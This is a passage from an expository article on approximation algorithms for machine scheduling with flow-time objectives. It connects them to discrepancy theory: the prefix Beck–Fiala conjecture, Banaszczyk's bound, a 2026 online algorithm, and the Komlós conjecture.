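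A simpler rule sends each new job to the available machine with the least unfinished work. It achieves a factor of $3 - \frac{2}{m}$ if the machines are identical and never close, but closing times can make it perform much worse. Suppose four machines close one after another, and a batch of jobs arrives just before each closing. The first batch has four jobs of 1/4 hour each, the second has three of 1/3 hour, the third has two of 1/2 hour, and the fourth has a single job of 1 hour.

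The rule spreads each batch over all machines still open, so the last machine receives 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.08 hours of work. Sending each batch entirely to the machine about to close would give every machine 1 hour. With $m$ machines, the ratio between these two loads grows in proportion to $\log m$.

### Signed vectors

Bansal and colleagues showed that their conjecture is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a special case of the prefix Beck–Fiala conjecture in discrepancy theory. That conjecture is about lists of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ in which the absolute values of each vector's entries add up to at most 1. The conjecture is that, for some universal constant $C$, we can always give each vector a plus or minus sign so that, for every $k$, all entries of the signed sum of the first $k$ vectors are between $-C$ and $C$. József Beck and Tibor Fiala proved in 1981 that $C = 2$ is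 enough if only the final sum matters.

In the special case that matters for scheduling, each vector has at most two nonzero entries. Suppose a job takes 6 hours on machine 1 or 4 hours on machine 2, and the fractional assignment splits it equally between them. Running the whole job on machine 1 raises that machine's load by 3 hours relative to the fractional assignment and lowers machine 2's by 2. Running it on machine 2 does the opposite. The two choices therefore correspond to adding or subtracting the vector $(3, -2)$, and the sum of the signed vectors over all jobs gives the difference between each machine's load and its fractional load.

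The halving method that Traub and colleagues used for planar networks extends this to other shares. It uses one signed vector for each pair of machines in each round. The total error is at most $2C d_{\max}$, where $C$ is the bound for signed vectors, and any share that is zero stays zero.

For equal jobs, the nonzero entries all have the same size, and known methods give a constant bound. Bansal and colleagues showed that these methods are unlikely to extend to vectors whose two entries can have any size. A constant bound for such vectors would give essentially the best possible guarantees for both maximum and total flow time.

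### The best known bounds

Wojciech Banaszczyk proved in 2012 that signs with $C = O(\sqrt{\log n})$ exist for any $n$ vectors. Bansal and colleagues used this to show that the linear program's optimum is within a factor of $O(\sqrt{\log n})$ of the true minimum of the maximum flow time. Banaszczyk's proof gave no efficient way to find the signs, so the best polynomial-time algorithm still had a factor of $O(\log n)$. In 2026, Ishaq Aden-Ali found a linear-time algorithm that achieves Banaszczyk's bound. Bérczi and colleagues reported in August that this makes $O(\sqrt{\log n})$ the best approximation factor in polynomial time.

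Aden-Ali's algorithm is online, so it chooses each sign before seeing the next vector. No online algorithm can achieve a constant bound, even for vectors with two nonzero entries. Liu and Reis cite a 1995 lower bound of order $(\log n)^{1/3}$, which holds even if the whole list of vectors is fixed in advance. A constant bound would therefore require an algorithm that looks ahead, which is possible when all the jobs and release times are known from the start.

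For weighted carpooling with $m$ machines, an older linear-algebra argument limits the error to $2m\,d_{\max}$, regardless of the number of jobs. This bound is a constant multiple of $d_{\max}$ when $m$ is fixed, but it grows with $m$.

By the method of Swamy and colleagues, any error bound for prefix-constrained assignment at most doubles if we also require that the cost not increase. Bérczi and colleagues also gave a direct cost-preserving algorithm with an error of $O(\log N)\,d_{\max}$, where $N$ is the number of allowed pairs of a machine and a job. The algorithm lists these pairs machine by machine and solves a linear program that keeps the running total of the load exact only at every fourth pair. At least a sixth of the variables are then 0 or 1, so the algorithm fixes them and repeats with the rest. Each round changes any running total by at most $6d_{\max}$, and $O(\log N)$ rounds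 are enough.

Mathematicians also settled a related question, the Komlós conjecture, in 2026. It says that the vectors in any list, each with Euclidean length at most 1, can be given plus or minus signs so that every entry of their sum is below a universal constant in absolute value. *Online Beck–Fiala Down to Logarithmic Sparsity* (2026) reports the resolution, and *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (2026) gives a simpler argument.

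These results do not improve the scheduling bounds, because they bound only the final sum, which Beck and Fiala had already done in 1981 for the vectors that arise in scheduling. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) treats the version for all prefixes as a separate problem, the strong Komlós conjecture. The vectors in the prefix Beck–Fiala conjecture also have Euclidean length at most 1, so the strong Komlós conjecture would imply it and would therefore give a constant-factor algorithm for maximum flow time.
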